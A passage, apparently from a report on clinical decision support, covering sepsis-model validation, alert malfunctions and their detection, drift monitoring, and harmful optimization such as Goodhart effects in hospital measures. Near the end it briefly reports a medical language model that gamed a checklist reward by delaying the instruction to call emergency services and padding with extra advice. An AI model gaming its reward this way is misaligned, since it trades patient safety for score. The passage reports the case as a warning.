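The new version outperformed the first at every site and threshold. On the same patients, the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 7 to 14 percent. The new version also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. Among the cases it caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before those signs, depending on the site.

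The thresholds strongly support local validation. If Michigan had copied MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would have caught fewer than 60 percent of cases, possibly far fewer. MetroHealth's staff would have received many more false alarms if the hospital had used Michigan's threshold of 14. Refitting the model at each site did not remove this difference. MetroHealth also had a better AUROC than Oregon but a lower PPV, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

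Under the net benefit rule, a hospital with a t of 15 percent should accept these alerts at three of the systems and reject them at Michigan, unless a higher threshold there brought the PPV above 15 percent. Michigan's results also exclude many early cases. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, and 30 percent of Michigan's sepsis cases began in that period. If the model caught 60 percent of the remaining cases, it caught about 42 percent of all sepsis cases.

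How researchers count alerts can matter as much as the choice of hospital. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version at the three Tufts Medicine hospitals around Boston, without refitting it. Clinicians never saw the model's scores. The researchers first evaluated each hospitalization once, by its highest score, using only the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis. The AUROC was 0.86, with 6 false alerts for every true one at a threshold of 25.

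They then evaluated the scores hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed each one within eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. The first method ignores false alarms that a patient triggers days before developing sepsis, although a nurse would have to respond to them. Patients without sepsis also had little time to trigger a false alarm, because they stayed a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with it.

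Hourly results in the four-system study were better, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 over periods of 4 or 12 hours. Refitting could explain part of this gap. So could the method used by Tuttle and colleagues, who calculated accuracy separately for each hour after admission and then averaged the results. Most sepsis at Tufts began within 12 hours of arrival, and their averages don't reflect whether a model scores patients higher during that period.

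The Tufts researchers also simulated silencing the alert for eight hours after it fired, and the AUROC fell to 0.53. An early false alarm can suppress a later, correct one. Lockout periods, which make rule-based alerts more tolerable, can therefore be dangerous for a sepsis model. A hospital should include the lockouts in its test.

### Sepsis Watch

Duke University Hospital built its own model, Sepsis Watch, and has used it since November 2018. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) ran it on 205,005 past encounters from four emergency departments at Summa Health in Ohio and found an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.96. This is good evidence that a model can work outside the hospital that built it, though all four departments belong to one health system and several of the researchers work at Duke.

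An earlier version of the article, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, reports that at 60 percent sensitivity the PPV was 16 to 24 percent. That is similar to the PPV of the second version of Epic's model, although the two studies used different definitions of sepsis. Even a model that ranks patients very well produces several false alarms for each true one when only about 3 percent of patients develop the condition.

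The article also shows how the threshold affects staff. At Summa's busiest emergency department, a threshold of 0.1 would produce 147 alerts a day, of which 2.1 percent would be correct, with an average warning of 7.1 hours. A threshold of 0.6 would produce 29 alerts a day, of which 20 percent would be correct, with a sensitivity of 84 percent and an average warning of 4.2 hours. Elsewhere the article gives 7 alerts a day with the same percentage correct, but that would be too few to catch most of the department's cases.

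Valan and colleagues suggest that managers adjust the threshold to the number of alerts staff can handle, after a silent trial in which clinicians check whether the flagged patients are worth reviewing. This is practical and can be consistent with the net benefit approach, since a false alarm does more harm when staff are already overloaded. But a hospital that starts from its current staffing may never consider whether the missed cases would justify hiring another nurse.

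### Accuracy and patient outcomes

None of these validations shows whether the alerts helped patients. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) compares care in two children's emergency departments before and after they adopted a purchased model. The model was less accurate than the vendor had reported, but children with sepsis received fluids about 17 minutes sooner and antibiotics about 10 minutes sooner, though chance could more easily explain the antibiotic difference. Deaths fell from 6 to 4 percent of sepsis cases, which was not statistically significant. The alert prompted the team to gather for a "sepsis huddle," and the huddle may have mattered as much as the score.

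*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a 2026 preprint, reports a larger effect. After clinicians began to see a model's scores, 1.21 percent of patients died in the hospital, compared with an expected 1.82 percent estimated from earlier patients. A one-third drop in all hospital deaths is surprisingly large for an alert about one condition, and sepsis was less common in the later period. Other changes in the hospital or its patients probably explain part of the difference.

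### What an informaticist can add

Local validation requires decisions that need both clinical and technical knowledge. For a sepsis model, someone has to define sepsis, decide how early an alert must come to be useful, and count alerts the way staff will receive them. It is best to validate the model while it runs silently. Live alerts can prompt doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that the usual definition of sepsis relies on, which makes the model look more accurate than it is.

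Validating a model locally also takes a lot of data. If 3 percent of patients develop sepsis, 1,000 encounters contain about 30 cases, and if the measured sensitivity is 60 percent, the true sensitivity could easily be anywhere from 42 to 78 percent. With 10,000 encounters and 300 cases, the range narrows to about 54 to 66 percent. A small hospital may have to wait a long time to collect enough cases or pool its data with similar hospitals.

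People in hybrid roles did much of the work described above. The Harris Health study came from emergency physicians and the system's own department of health informatics and data science, and several of the researchers on the four-system study work in informatics centers. These examples don't show that the work requires people in hybrid roles. A statistician and an experienced sepsis nurse could produce the same table of alerts and cases if they met often enough to agree on what to count.

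The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* puts more weight on involving the users. It contrasts Epic's first version with TREWS, a sepsis model that Johns Hopkins developed with nurses and intensive care doctors. TREWS had better results for patients, but the commentary acknowledges that the two models also differ in their training data, definitions of sepsis and the support they received. A hospital that buys a finished model cannot design it with its staff, but it can still involve them in choosing the threshold and the response.

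Users can also prompt a hospital to switch a model off. In April 2020, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts after nurses complained that there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. From the three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case to the three weeks after, the number of hospital patients fell by 35 percent, while daily alerts rose by 43 percent. Hospitals had canceled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker, which may explain the rise. The nurses had noticed a real change, but measuring it and identifying a possible cause required data from the whole system.

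Good validation doesn't always lead a hospital to reject a weak model. Harris Health adopted the first version about a year and a half after the Michigan results came out. All four systems in the 2026 study, including Michigan, used the first version for live alerts until they switched to the second. They could not test both versions silently because they depended on the alerts for patient care. Keeping the first version may have been reasonable, because by the net benefit calculation it could still be better than no alert for a hospital willing to check nine or more patients to find one case. But in August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations were still using it, three years after Epic had released a better one.

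## Malfunctions and how they are found

A model that passes local validation, or a carefully tuned alert, can still break later. A malfunction is a system's failure to work as designed, whereas a badly specified system works as designed but the design is wrong.

Suppose the live-vaccine rule gives no warning for a patient who recently had rituximab. If the rule's writer forgot rituximab, the specification was bad. If the writer included it, but the pharmacy has since given the drug a new code that isn't in the rule, the rule has malfunctioned. The patient is in the same danger either way. A specialist who rereads the rule could spot a missing drug, but would not notice an outdated code.

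### Four malfunctions at one hospital

*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) examines four cases at Brigham and Women's Hospital. The hospital had developed the EHR that its outpatient clinics then used, so the researchers could read the source code and interview its developers.

The first case involved amiodarone, a heart rhythm drug that can disturb the thyroid. An alert suggested a thyroid test for patients who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not had the test in the past year. In November 2009, the EHR's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the alert's rule. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so their alerts continued, but the alert never appeared for patients who started the drug after the change. This had no visible effect for the first year, because the new patients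 would not have qualified yet. The number of alerts then fell gradually as new patients replaced old ones.

In February 2013, one of the researchers happened to choose this alert for a demonstration, and it failed to appear for several test patients. The hospital corrected the rule the next day.

The team then graphed the daily firings of all 201 active alerts and found that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011. The change log, which staff kept by hand, showed no edits to the rule since 2006, and the automatic audit log was faulty, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to find the cause. Someone had added conditions for sex and smoking status to the rule without specifying which values to accept, and the software treated both conditions as false for every child. Whoever did this may have meant to edit a different rule. Someone removed the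 conditions before anyone investigated, again without recording the change.

The third case began with a software upgrade that included a minor cleanup of the reminder code. The cleanup should not have changed how reminders worked, but it triggered them throughout the system. For example, the chart of a healthy two-month-old boy showed reminders for a mammogram and a Pap smear.

In the fourth case, an alert recommended drugs such as aspirin for patients with coronary artery disease who were not taking one. The alert relied on a separate service to identify these drugs. After a server restart, the service no longer identified any, so the alert appeared even for patients on aspirin.

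To estimate the size of each malfunction, the researchers fitted a linear model to the days when the alert was working normally:

expected firings = a + b × date + c × weekend

"Weekend" is 1 on Saturdays and Sundays and 0 on other days. The b term allows for the usual growth in alerts over time, and the c term for quieter weekends. The researchers compared the total number of firings the model predicted during the malfunction with the number in the log. For amiodarone, the model predicted 33,293 firings and the log showed 23,519, so about 9,774 were missing.

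| Malfunction | Duration | Estimated effect | How people found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amiodarone alert | November 2009 to February 2013 | 9,774 missing | By chance, in a demonstration |
| Lead screening alert | 850 days | 176,708 missing | Graphs of firings, after it had ended |
| Upgrade, all alerts | A few days | 859,182 extra | User reports |
| Coronary disease alert | 19 days | 69,592 extra | User reports |

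These figures count alerts, and the number of patients is smaller because one alert can fire several times in a visit. The model did not detect the malfunctions, because someone had to mark the abnormal days before it could be used to measure them. According to the article's methods section, firing data revealed the last three cases, but according to its descriptions of the two surges, users reported them.

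### Why missing alerts go unnoticed

An extra alert interrupts someone who can often see that it is wrong, but a doctor can notice a missing alert only by remembering that it should have appeared. Doctors who have forgotten the test need the reminder most and are the least likely to notice that it is gone. The amiodarone fault was especially hard to spot because doctors still saw the alert for their older patients.

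*Leveraging 10 Days of Alert Malfunction* (2026) describes a new alert that fired 1,866 times in five days. Clinicians dismissed it 91 percent of the time and complained, and the organization removed it within ten days of its release. The alert had gone through a well-established committee process, but a review found gaps in testing, monitoring and user involvement.

User reports are still the usual way hospitals learn of malfunctions. Wright and colleagues emailed a survey to a mailing list for chief medical information officers and received 29 replies. Twenty-seven officers had experienced a malfunction, and 19 experienced them at least once a year. Users had reported malfunctions to 24 of the officers, while only 6 had found any by reviewing reports on CDS performance. Two were very confident that their procedures would stop every malfunction before it reached users, and none was totally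 confident.

The survey is weak evidence of how common malfunctions are. The officers chose whether to reply, and those who had dealt with a malfunction had more reason to reply. Respondents could also report only the malfunctions they knew about, so the true frequency at their hospitals may be higher.

### What goes wrong

In *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, Wright, Ai and colleagues later collected 68 cases from 14 American sites, most of which used commercial EHRs. They classified each case by its cause, how people discovered it, when it began and how it affected the alert.

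| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Error in building the rule | 14 | A rule for inhaled fluticasone also fires for the nasal spray |
| Error in designing the rule | 11 | A rule for all heparins lists only one kind |
| New code or term | 10 | A new form of carbamazepine is missing from the rule's drug list |
| Defect in the EHR software | 10 | An import tool scrambles diagnosis codes |
| Move between computer environments | 7 | An untested rule goes live along with a tested batch |
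| New values | 6 | Stored weights change from pounds to kilograms |
| Outside service | 4 | A drug classification service fails |
| Text doesn't match the logic | 3 | An alert cites the problem list but also uses diagnoses from visits |
| Rule switched on or off by mistake | 2 | A flu reminder stays off while the person responsible is on leave |
| Shared component | 1 | Editing a list of diagnoses for one rule breaks another |

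Under the narrower definition used here, only the 11 design errors among the 68 malfunctions count as bad specifications. Better elicitation of requirements might have prevented those 11, but it would do little about scrambled codes. The wrong lockout period that the Dallas team caught in its stroke alert was an error in building the alert.

Users found 37 of the 68 problems. Another 17 were found by reviewing data on alert firing, 5 by reviewing override comments and 5 by testing. Testing catches more faults than these numbers show, because the researchers left out most faults that hospitals had caught before an alert went live. In 33 cases alerts fired when they should not have, and in 18 they failed to fire. The true share of missing alerts is probably larger, since they are harder to notice.

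### Watching the firing rate

Oregon Health & Science University searched for malfunctions in its commercial EHR, made by Epic. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, describe how an expert examined graphs of 226 alerts over five years and picked out 21 with unusual patterns. The researchers confirmed four as malfunctions and found innocent explanations for eight. They could not classify the other nine. Neither users nor analysts had noticed any of the four malfunctions before:

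- One alert directed doctors who ordered the blood thinner enoxaparin to a required order set. It depended on a dummy entry in the drug list, and stopped working for most doctors when routine pharmacy maintenance replaced the dummy with the real drug.
- A reminder to give flu vaccine before discharge stayed off for two flu seasons because nobody had switched it back on.
- An alert about missing height measurements, which clinicians need for calculating many chemotherapy doses, stopped because it was tied to a department that was no longer active in the EHR.
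- An alert for patients with coronary disease fired at least twice as often after an edit that should have reduced it.

The researchers also tried control charts, a method from manufacturing that flags unusual counts. One test flags a count more than three standard deviations from the average, and another flags eight counts in a row on the same side of it. The charts suited 154 of the alerts and flagged 62 of them, including 18 of the 19 that the expert had picked out. Measured against the expert's judgment, the charts had a sensitivity of 95 percent and a PPV of 29 percent. The researchers confirmed three of the 62 as malfunctions, but they did not investigate the 44 that the expert had not picked out. An analyst who had to check every flag could also develop alert fatigue.

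More elaborate statistics also work on known cases. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* describes an earlier comparison in which all six methods tried on four CDS systems found the known malfunctions. Finding an unknown malfunction is harder, because someone has to decide which changes are faults. The surge in overrides of Mayo's isolation alert, for instance, came from a new masking policy. Firing rates also reveal little about an alert that has been wrong from the start, as 37 of the 68 in the taxonomy had been, because there is no normal period to compare it with.

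Expertise was most useful for explaining what the graphs showed. The reviewer in Oregon had to know that flu alerts should rise and fall with the seasons, and the researchers then consulted CDS analysts, clinical users and pharmacy informaticists. Even the pharmacy informaticists involved in the coronary disease edit could not explain why it had increased the alerts. Brigham and Women's had advanced tools and a dedicated team for managing its rules, yet the amiodarone alert was faulty for more than three years. Having people in hybrid roles was therefore not enough to catch these faults unless someone also looked at the logs, as with the lead alert, where the gap in firings was obvious once they were graphed.

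### Regression tests

A regression test checks that a change has not broken something that used to work. MYCIN's engineers did this when they reran old cases after editing a rule. For an EHR, it means keeping a set of test patients and, after any change, running every alert on them, including alerts that nobody intended to change.

Wright and colleagues recommend such tests after changes to CDS and major software upgrades. A two-year-old test patient with no lead result would have exposed the accidental edit, and a test patient who was a healthy baby boy would have exposed the faulty upgrade. They also recommend running the tests in the live system, because a rule can work in the test environment and fail in the live one. Wright, Ai and colleagues report that some hospitals prohibit testing in the live system. It also helps if someone other than the rule's builder runs the tests, because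 the builder may repeat the same mistaken assumption.

Regression tests would not necessarily catch the other two malfunctions. A test patient created before 2009 would still have had amiodarone's old code, so the test would have passed. The test would have to place a new order for the drug, as a doctor would. The drug classification service failed after a restart, when nobody had changed a rule, so the hospital needed to check the service itself. A simple automatic check could query the service every hour to confirm that it classifies aspirin as an antiplatelet drug.

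Monitoring can catch malfunctions that tests miss. At one site covered by the taxonomy, an outside service that assessed whether imaging orders were appropriate stopped sending results for four days. Nobody complained, but an automated monitor detected that the alert had dropped from more than 1,000 firings a day to none.

### Models that keep producing scores

When a predictive model's input data change, the model usually keeps producing scores. If a laboratory result stops arriving, the software may fill in a typical value, and the number of alerts may hardly change even though some are for the wrong patients.

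An early example is a sepsis model trained on intensive care data from 2008 to 2010. Its AUROC was 0.73 at first but had fallen below 0.60 by the end of 2015. Mayo Clinic Platform's *lessons learned from misaligned algorithms* (2022) attributes the decline to changes in the model's inputs, including an update to the diagnosis codes at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

Hospitals can look for such changes by monitoring a model's inputs. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model that Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organization, used to choose chronically ill patients for nursing follow-up. In March 2023, Clalit's laboratories switched to a new test kit for an enzyme called LDH, and the results shifted. The monitoring system detected the shift in the middle of the year. It probably made little difference to patients, because LDH was not among the model's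 most important inputs. The same change in a more important test could have altered which patients the model chose.

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems at a large health care organization for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. The sepsis model's AUROC was 0.80 in validation, 0.79 in the first six months of use and 0.75 after that. Its calibration, meaning how well its predicted risks matched the actual ones, deteriorated sooner. The calibration slope, which should be close to 1, fell from 0.99 to 0.86 and then to 0.69. While the AUROC still looked acceptable, a threshold chosen to match a 10 percent risk would gradually have begun alerting staff at a different risk.

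The loss of calibration was more closely associated with missing and late inputs, such as recent vital signs and pending laboratory results, than with changes in patient demographics. A hospital can count missing inputs immediately, whereas confirmed sepsis diagnoses took 3 to 14 days to become available. The study covers only four systems at one organization, and its associations don't prove that missing data caused the decline. Some of the decline may not strictly be malfunction. If nurses start recording vital signs later in their shifts, the model still works as designed, but with less information than its developers expected.

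A model's inputs can also differ from the data it was developed on as soon as it goes live. *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* (2025) reports that this happened with a model that predicts genetic sequencing results. Its inputs had different distributions in live use, even though its developers had carefully matched their historical data to the live EHR.

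Someone must be responsible for acting on these signals. At Stanford Health Care, staff check deployed AI systems for errors and for unintended effects of changes elsewhere in the hospital's IT. Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, recommend that each system's monitoring plan state what to measure, when to review it, who must respond and how. They acknowledge that the cost of monitoring is a problem for health systems with few resources.

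### Updates to language models

When a hospital uses a language model, another company may change it without the hospital's knowledge. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes an unannounced update that was discovered through complaints on developer forums, about 168 hours after it began. No monitoring alert had fired, and counting errors would not have revealed the update because the software was still returning answers normally.

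*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends using regression sets to check whether known failures return after a change to a system's model, instructions, tools or record templates. It also recommends that clinicians review new cases, because patients change.

Researchers have also begun to monitor the text itself. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, tested this on notes drafted by an AI scribe, which writes up visits from recordings (*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, 2026). Before processing each new note, their program bets on how the notes may have changed, for example that they now contain less irrelevant material. It wins if the new note fits that description better than 30 notes from before monitoring began, and it raises an alarm when its accumulated winnings pass a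 threshold. With a threshold of 1,000, the average wait for a false alarm should be at least about 1,000 notes.

The researchers tried the program on rheumatology notes from the 60 days before and after a known update to the scribe. It detected the change faster than methods that looked for a fixed kind of difference. One version also described the change: clinicians restructured the drafts and deleted unnecessary text less often. Rheumatologists confirmed that the update had improved the notes, making them better organized and more precise about medications.

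## Harmful optimization: when a system meets its objective and patients do worse

Harmful optimization occurs when a system meets its stated objective and leaves patients worse off. Suppose a hospital wants doctors to stop ordering warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, and it uses an alert to discourage the combination. The alert might appear for exactly the right patients and doctors might follow it, but a patient with a serious infection might go without an antibiotic as a result. The hospital would have met its objective, so the fault would lie in the objective itself. This differs from a malfunction, such as the alert no longer appearing, and from inaccuracy, such as a bleeding-risk model giving high scores to the wrong patients.

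Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. There are usually several ways to improve a number, and some do nothing to improve what it was meant to measure. The resulting harm is hard to detect because the figures a hospital normally watches, such as acceptance rates, firing counts and AUROC, can all look good. The care-management algorithm, for example, predicted cost well but passed over sicker Black patients.

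### An alert that blocked the order

At the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, pharmacists used to phone any clinician who ordered warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole together, but some clinicians prescribed both anyway. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial, begun in August 2006, of a stronger measure. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians at two hospitals, most of them resident physicians, to either a new alert or the usual phone calls.

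The alert blocked the order. A clinician with a good reason could phone the pharmacist or enter that the antibiotic was to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weak immune systems. Clinicians could not continue simply by promising to monitor the patient, as they can with an ordinary warfarin warning.

Prescribing changed as the researchers had intended. They counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 57 percent of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5 percent of the 148 occasions in the control group when the alert would have appeared. The reordering rate was therefore about half as high with the alert, at 43 percent compared with 86.5 percent. Strom and Schinnar describe clinicians with the alert as 88 percent less likely to reorder, but this figure seems to refer to the odds.

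The alerts involved 52 patients, and four of them did not get treatment they needed on time. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The university's ethics board considered this serious enough to end the trial early. The same board had initially questioned whether it was ethical to withhold the alert from the control group.

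Judged by its log alone, the alert was a success. The researchers themselves found the delays within about six months because the board had approved the trial with a plan for monthly monitoring, and because they had decided to check for two adverse outcomes, delayed antibiotics and interrupted warfarin.

Four patients out of 52 is a lot for an alert meant to improve safety, but the trial doesn't show that the alert did more harm than good. The patients' records contained no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused, and Penn Medicine reported that none of the four came to harm. Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that nobody had worked out how much bleeding the alert prevented. They also looked only for delays that the alert had probably caused, so there is no comparable count for the control group.

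A careful reader might have caught part of the problem in the alert's wording. The message prohibited the combination "except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. It described no such exception for warfarin, which was involved in two of the four delays, although a call to the pharmacist would have worked for either drug.

### Kidney alerts at six hospitals

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of the kidneys' ability to filter blood. It causes no symptoms, so doctors often miss it, although a blood test for creatinine, a waste product, can reveal it. Many American health systems and Britain's National Health Service introduced alerts for it, assuming that doctors who knew about the injury would treat it better.

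*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested that assumption in 6,030 patients at six hospitals of the Yale New Haven Health System. When someone opened the chart of a patient whose creatinine had risen enough, the EHR randomly assigned that patient to have alerts or not. For patients in the alert group, a pop-up appeared to anyone who could write orders. It let them add the injury to the problem list and linked to an order set for tests. The researchers limited the order set to steps with minimal risk, so it left out intravenous fluids.

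Clinicians noticed the alerts. They recorded the injury for 70 percent of patients in the alert group and 63 percent in the control group, and ordered slightly more urine tests, creatinine tests and fluids for the alert group. The main outcome was worsening of the injury, dialysis or death within 14 days.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| All six hospitals, main outcome | 21.3% | 20.9% |
| All six hospitals, deaths | 8.9% | 8.9% |
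| Two non-teaching hospitals, main outcome | 24.3% | 16.3% |
| Two non-teaching hospitals, deaths | 15.6% (59 of 379) | 8.6% (33 of 386) |

Overall, the alerts made no detectable difference. At the two non-teaching hospitals, however, about 27 more patients died in the alert group than would have died at the control group's death rate. At the four teaching hospitals, deaths were somewhat lower with the alert, but the difference could be due to chance.

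Taken alone, the difference in deaths at the non-teaching hospitals was unlikely to arise by chance (P = 0.003). The control group's death rate was not unusually low either, since 8.6 percent of similar patients at these hospitals had died in the two years before the trial. But the researchers decided to separate teaching from non-teaching hospitals only after seeing the results, and a trial that makes many comparisons will produce some striking differences by chance. Adjusting for differences between the patients reduced the relative risk of death from 1.82 to 1.58. Wilson and colleagues treat the finding as a hypothesis, which seems right, but it is worrying for an alert that hospitals had already adopted widely.

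The researchers could not explain the deaths. They found that extra fluids, drugs, kidney consultations and the number of other alerts did not account for them. The alert may have distracted doctors from more important problems, or prompted them to act when no action was needed. Teaching hospitals may also have had more safeguards against mistakes such as wrong doses.

Nobody noticed the excess deaths during the 22-month trial. An independent safety board reviewed the data four times, but its analyses did not examine each hospital separately, and the investigators did not know which patients had alerts until enrollment ended. The researchers found the difference using a statistical test for variation between hospitals, which they had added to their plan in May 2018, before alerts began at the two hospitals where they later found harm. According to Yale Daily News, Wilson said the result was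 the opposite of what the researchers expected. The findings appeared in January 2021, 13 months after the last patient enrolled.

A later review, *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024), combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no significant effect of kidney alerts on deaths. Patients with alerts were 9 percent less likely to get worse and 16 percent more likely to have dialysis, although the evidence on dialysis was of very low certainty. The review did not compare teaching and non-teaching hospitals, so it can't settle the question the Yale trial raised.

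One possible remedy is to give doctors advice along with the warning. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 2,208 patients in China that combined the alert with recommended steps. Doctors changed their care, but patients did no better. Wilson's group then tried recommendations tailored to each patient, and HCPLive reports that these made no difference to a combined measure of worsening injury, dialysis and death. A plausible reason is that doctors have few proven treatments for acute kidney injury, so better recognition was unlikely to help much.

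### Four hours to give antibiotics

A performance measure gives a hospital an objective, much as developers give one to software, and the hospital may build alerts and order sets to meet it. In the early 2000s, Medicare and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, judged hospitals partly by how soon patients with pneumonia received antibiotics. The limit was at first eight hours after arrival and later four. Hospitals' scores became public in 2004.

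The score was the share of patients discharged with a pneumonia diagnosis who had received antibiotics within the four-hour limit. Suppose 100 people arrive with coughs and breathlessness, 40 of them have pneumonia, and doctors can be sure of only 30 of those cases in that time. If the doctors wait until they are sure, the hospital scores 30 out of 40, or 75 percent. If they give everyone antibiotics immediately, it scores 100 percent. The 60 people who didn't need the drugs don't affect the score, because they leave with another diagnosis, such as heart failure.

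Two studies suggest that pneumonia diagnoses became less accurate under the four-hour limit for giving antibiotics. *Misdiagnosis of community-acquired pneumonia and inappropriate utilization of antibiotics* (Kanwar, Brar and colleagues, 2007) compared patients admitted with suspected pneumonia in the first halves of 2003 and 2005, before and after national guidelines adopted the limit. The share who received antibiotics within four hours rose from 54 to 66 percent, but the share who turned out to have pneumonia fell from 76 to 59 percent. Deaths did not change significantly. *Antibiotic timing and errors in diagnosing pneumonia* (Welker, Huston and McCue, 2008) found that emergency doctors' diagnoses also became less accurate when the limit fell from eight hours to four. The average wait for antibiotics fell only from 167 minutes, already well below four hours, to 158.

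National data, by contrast, showed little change in pneumonia diagnoses or antibiotic use after public reporting began. *Reporting Hospitals' Antibiotic Timing in Pneumonia* (2009) examined 13,042 emergency visits for respiratory symptoms from 2001 to 2005. Doctors diagnosed pneumonia in 10 percent of visits before public reporting and 11 percent afterwards, and gave antibiotics in 34 percent before and 35 percent afterwards. Hospitals with better scores mainly had shorter waits for all patients, which is a real improvement.

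The studies disagree partly because they counted different patients. The two smaller studies included only patients whom doctors had admitted with a diagnosis of pneumonia, while the national study included everyone with respiratory symptoms. But the national study had no way to verify the diagnoses and no data on which hospitals had money at stake. The rule probably led to unnecessary antibiotics at some hospitals without having a large effect nationally. None of the three studies found that it increased deaths.

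Emergency doctors recognized the danger by thinking about their own work. *Pay for performance for antibiotic timing in pneumonia* (2006) warned that rushing to treat some patients could delay care for others. In 2007, HCPLive quoted an emergency physician, Dr. Fee, who expected hospitals to give antibiotics to people without pneumonia to meet the standard. These warnings came two or three years after public reporting began. In the Society of Hospital Medicine's *Door to Antibiotics Time in Pneumonia* (2008), the physician Robert Wachter wrote that the people who introduced the measure had not tested it in practice or consulted the doctors it would affect. He suggested that lung and infection specialists underestimated the problem because they usually see patients whose pneumonia is already obvious.

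By mid-2008, the limit was six hours and the score excluded cases with an uncertain diagnosis. The Infectious Diseases Society of America dropped the time limit from its guidelines and recommended only that patients receive the first dose in the emergency department.

Developers can run into the same problem when they train software to raise a score. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* describes a language model for medical consultations that earned points for each item it covered on a checklist. After training, the model could delay the decisive instruction, such as telling the patient to call emergency services, and recover the lost points with extra advice. Its answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's when judged by a separate set of physicians' criteria. The study did not measure harm to patients.

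### The dispute over SEP-1

Medicare's SEP-1 measure covers a set of steps for treating sepsis, including blood cultures, antibiotics and, for some patients, a large volume of fluid. A hospital gets no credit for a patient if staff miss a single step (Healio, 2023). Medicare has published hospitals' compliance since 2018. Under a rule it finalized in 2023, compliance also affects hospitals' payments from fiscal year 2026.

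As with pneumonia, critics of SEP-1 argue that many serious conditions look like sepsis at first, and that the measure pushes doctors to treat all of them as sepsis. The Pediatric Infectious Diseases Society (PIDS, 2023) warned that broad-spectrum antibiotics would be given to patients who have a virus, could take a narrower drug, or have no infection. It added that SEP-1 had not reduced deaths in practice.

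Defenders of SEP-1 have evidence too. In The Hospitalist, Steven Simpson cites Medicare's own analysis, in which 22.2 percent of patients died when their care met the measure and 26.3 percent died when it did not. Hospitals met it for fewer than half of patients. If the treatment caused the whole difference, full compliance would prevent 14,000 to 15,000 deaths a year. Sepsis Alliance, a patient organization, points out that the first hours of care strongly affect who survives, and that SEP-1 is the only standardized national measure of care in those hours. Medicare considered the complaints about paperwork and antibiotic overuse but disagreed that the burden outweighed the benefits, according to *Dr. Pronovost's wish for SEP-1 and other quality measurements* in Becker's Hospital Review.

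The difference in deaths may not come from the treatment. A patient with an obvious infection is easier to treat on schedule, and may also be more likely to survive, than one who arrives with several illnesses and confusing symptoms. *Another study questions SEP-1 bundle*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that a study led by Chanu Rhee found no link between compliance and deaths after adjusting for other illnesses, severity and the complexity of the case. It also describes a review of 17 observational studies that found no good evidence of a benefit for most patients. Studies of this kind can miss a real benefit, especially one limited to the sickest patients, so neither result proves that SEP-1 is useless. SEP-1 is therefore only a possible case of harmful optimization. It has been in use since 2015, and the people who track it still disagree about whether it saves lives.

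Measuring patients' outcomes instead of doctors' actions avoids some of these problems but has others. *HHS's Increasing Focus on Sepsis* (Anishchenko and Murphy, 2026) describes a Medicare proposal to cut payments to hospitals where too many sepsis patients return within 30 days. The American Hospital Association reports that Medicare has since adopted a sepsis readmission measure, with an extra year before it affects payments. A patient who dies at home can't be readmitted, so a hospital could do well on this measure while more of its patients die. Sepsis Alliance supports tracking deaths as well, which would let Medicare catch this.

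### When the prediction comes true

A predictive model can cause harm in a way that makes it look more accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2023) gives the example of radiotherapy for people with terminal cancer. The treatment has unpleasant side effects, so a hospital reserves it for the patients it expects to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumor grows. People with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiation, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who benefit.

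To see what happens to the model's accuracy, suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumors and 100 with fast-growing ones. Among patients with slow-growing tumors, 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Among those with fast-growing tumors, 40 survive six months with radiotherapy and 20 without it.

| | Survivors, slow tumors | Survivors, fast tumors | All survivors | AUROC |
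|---|---|---|---|---|
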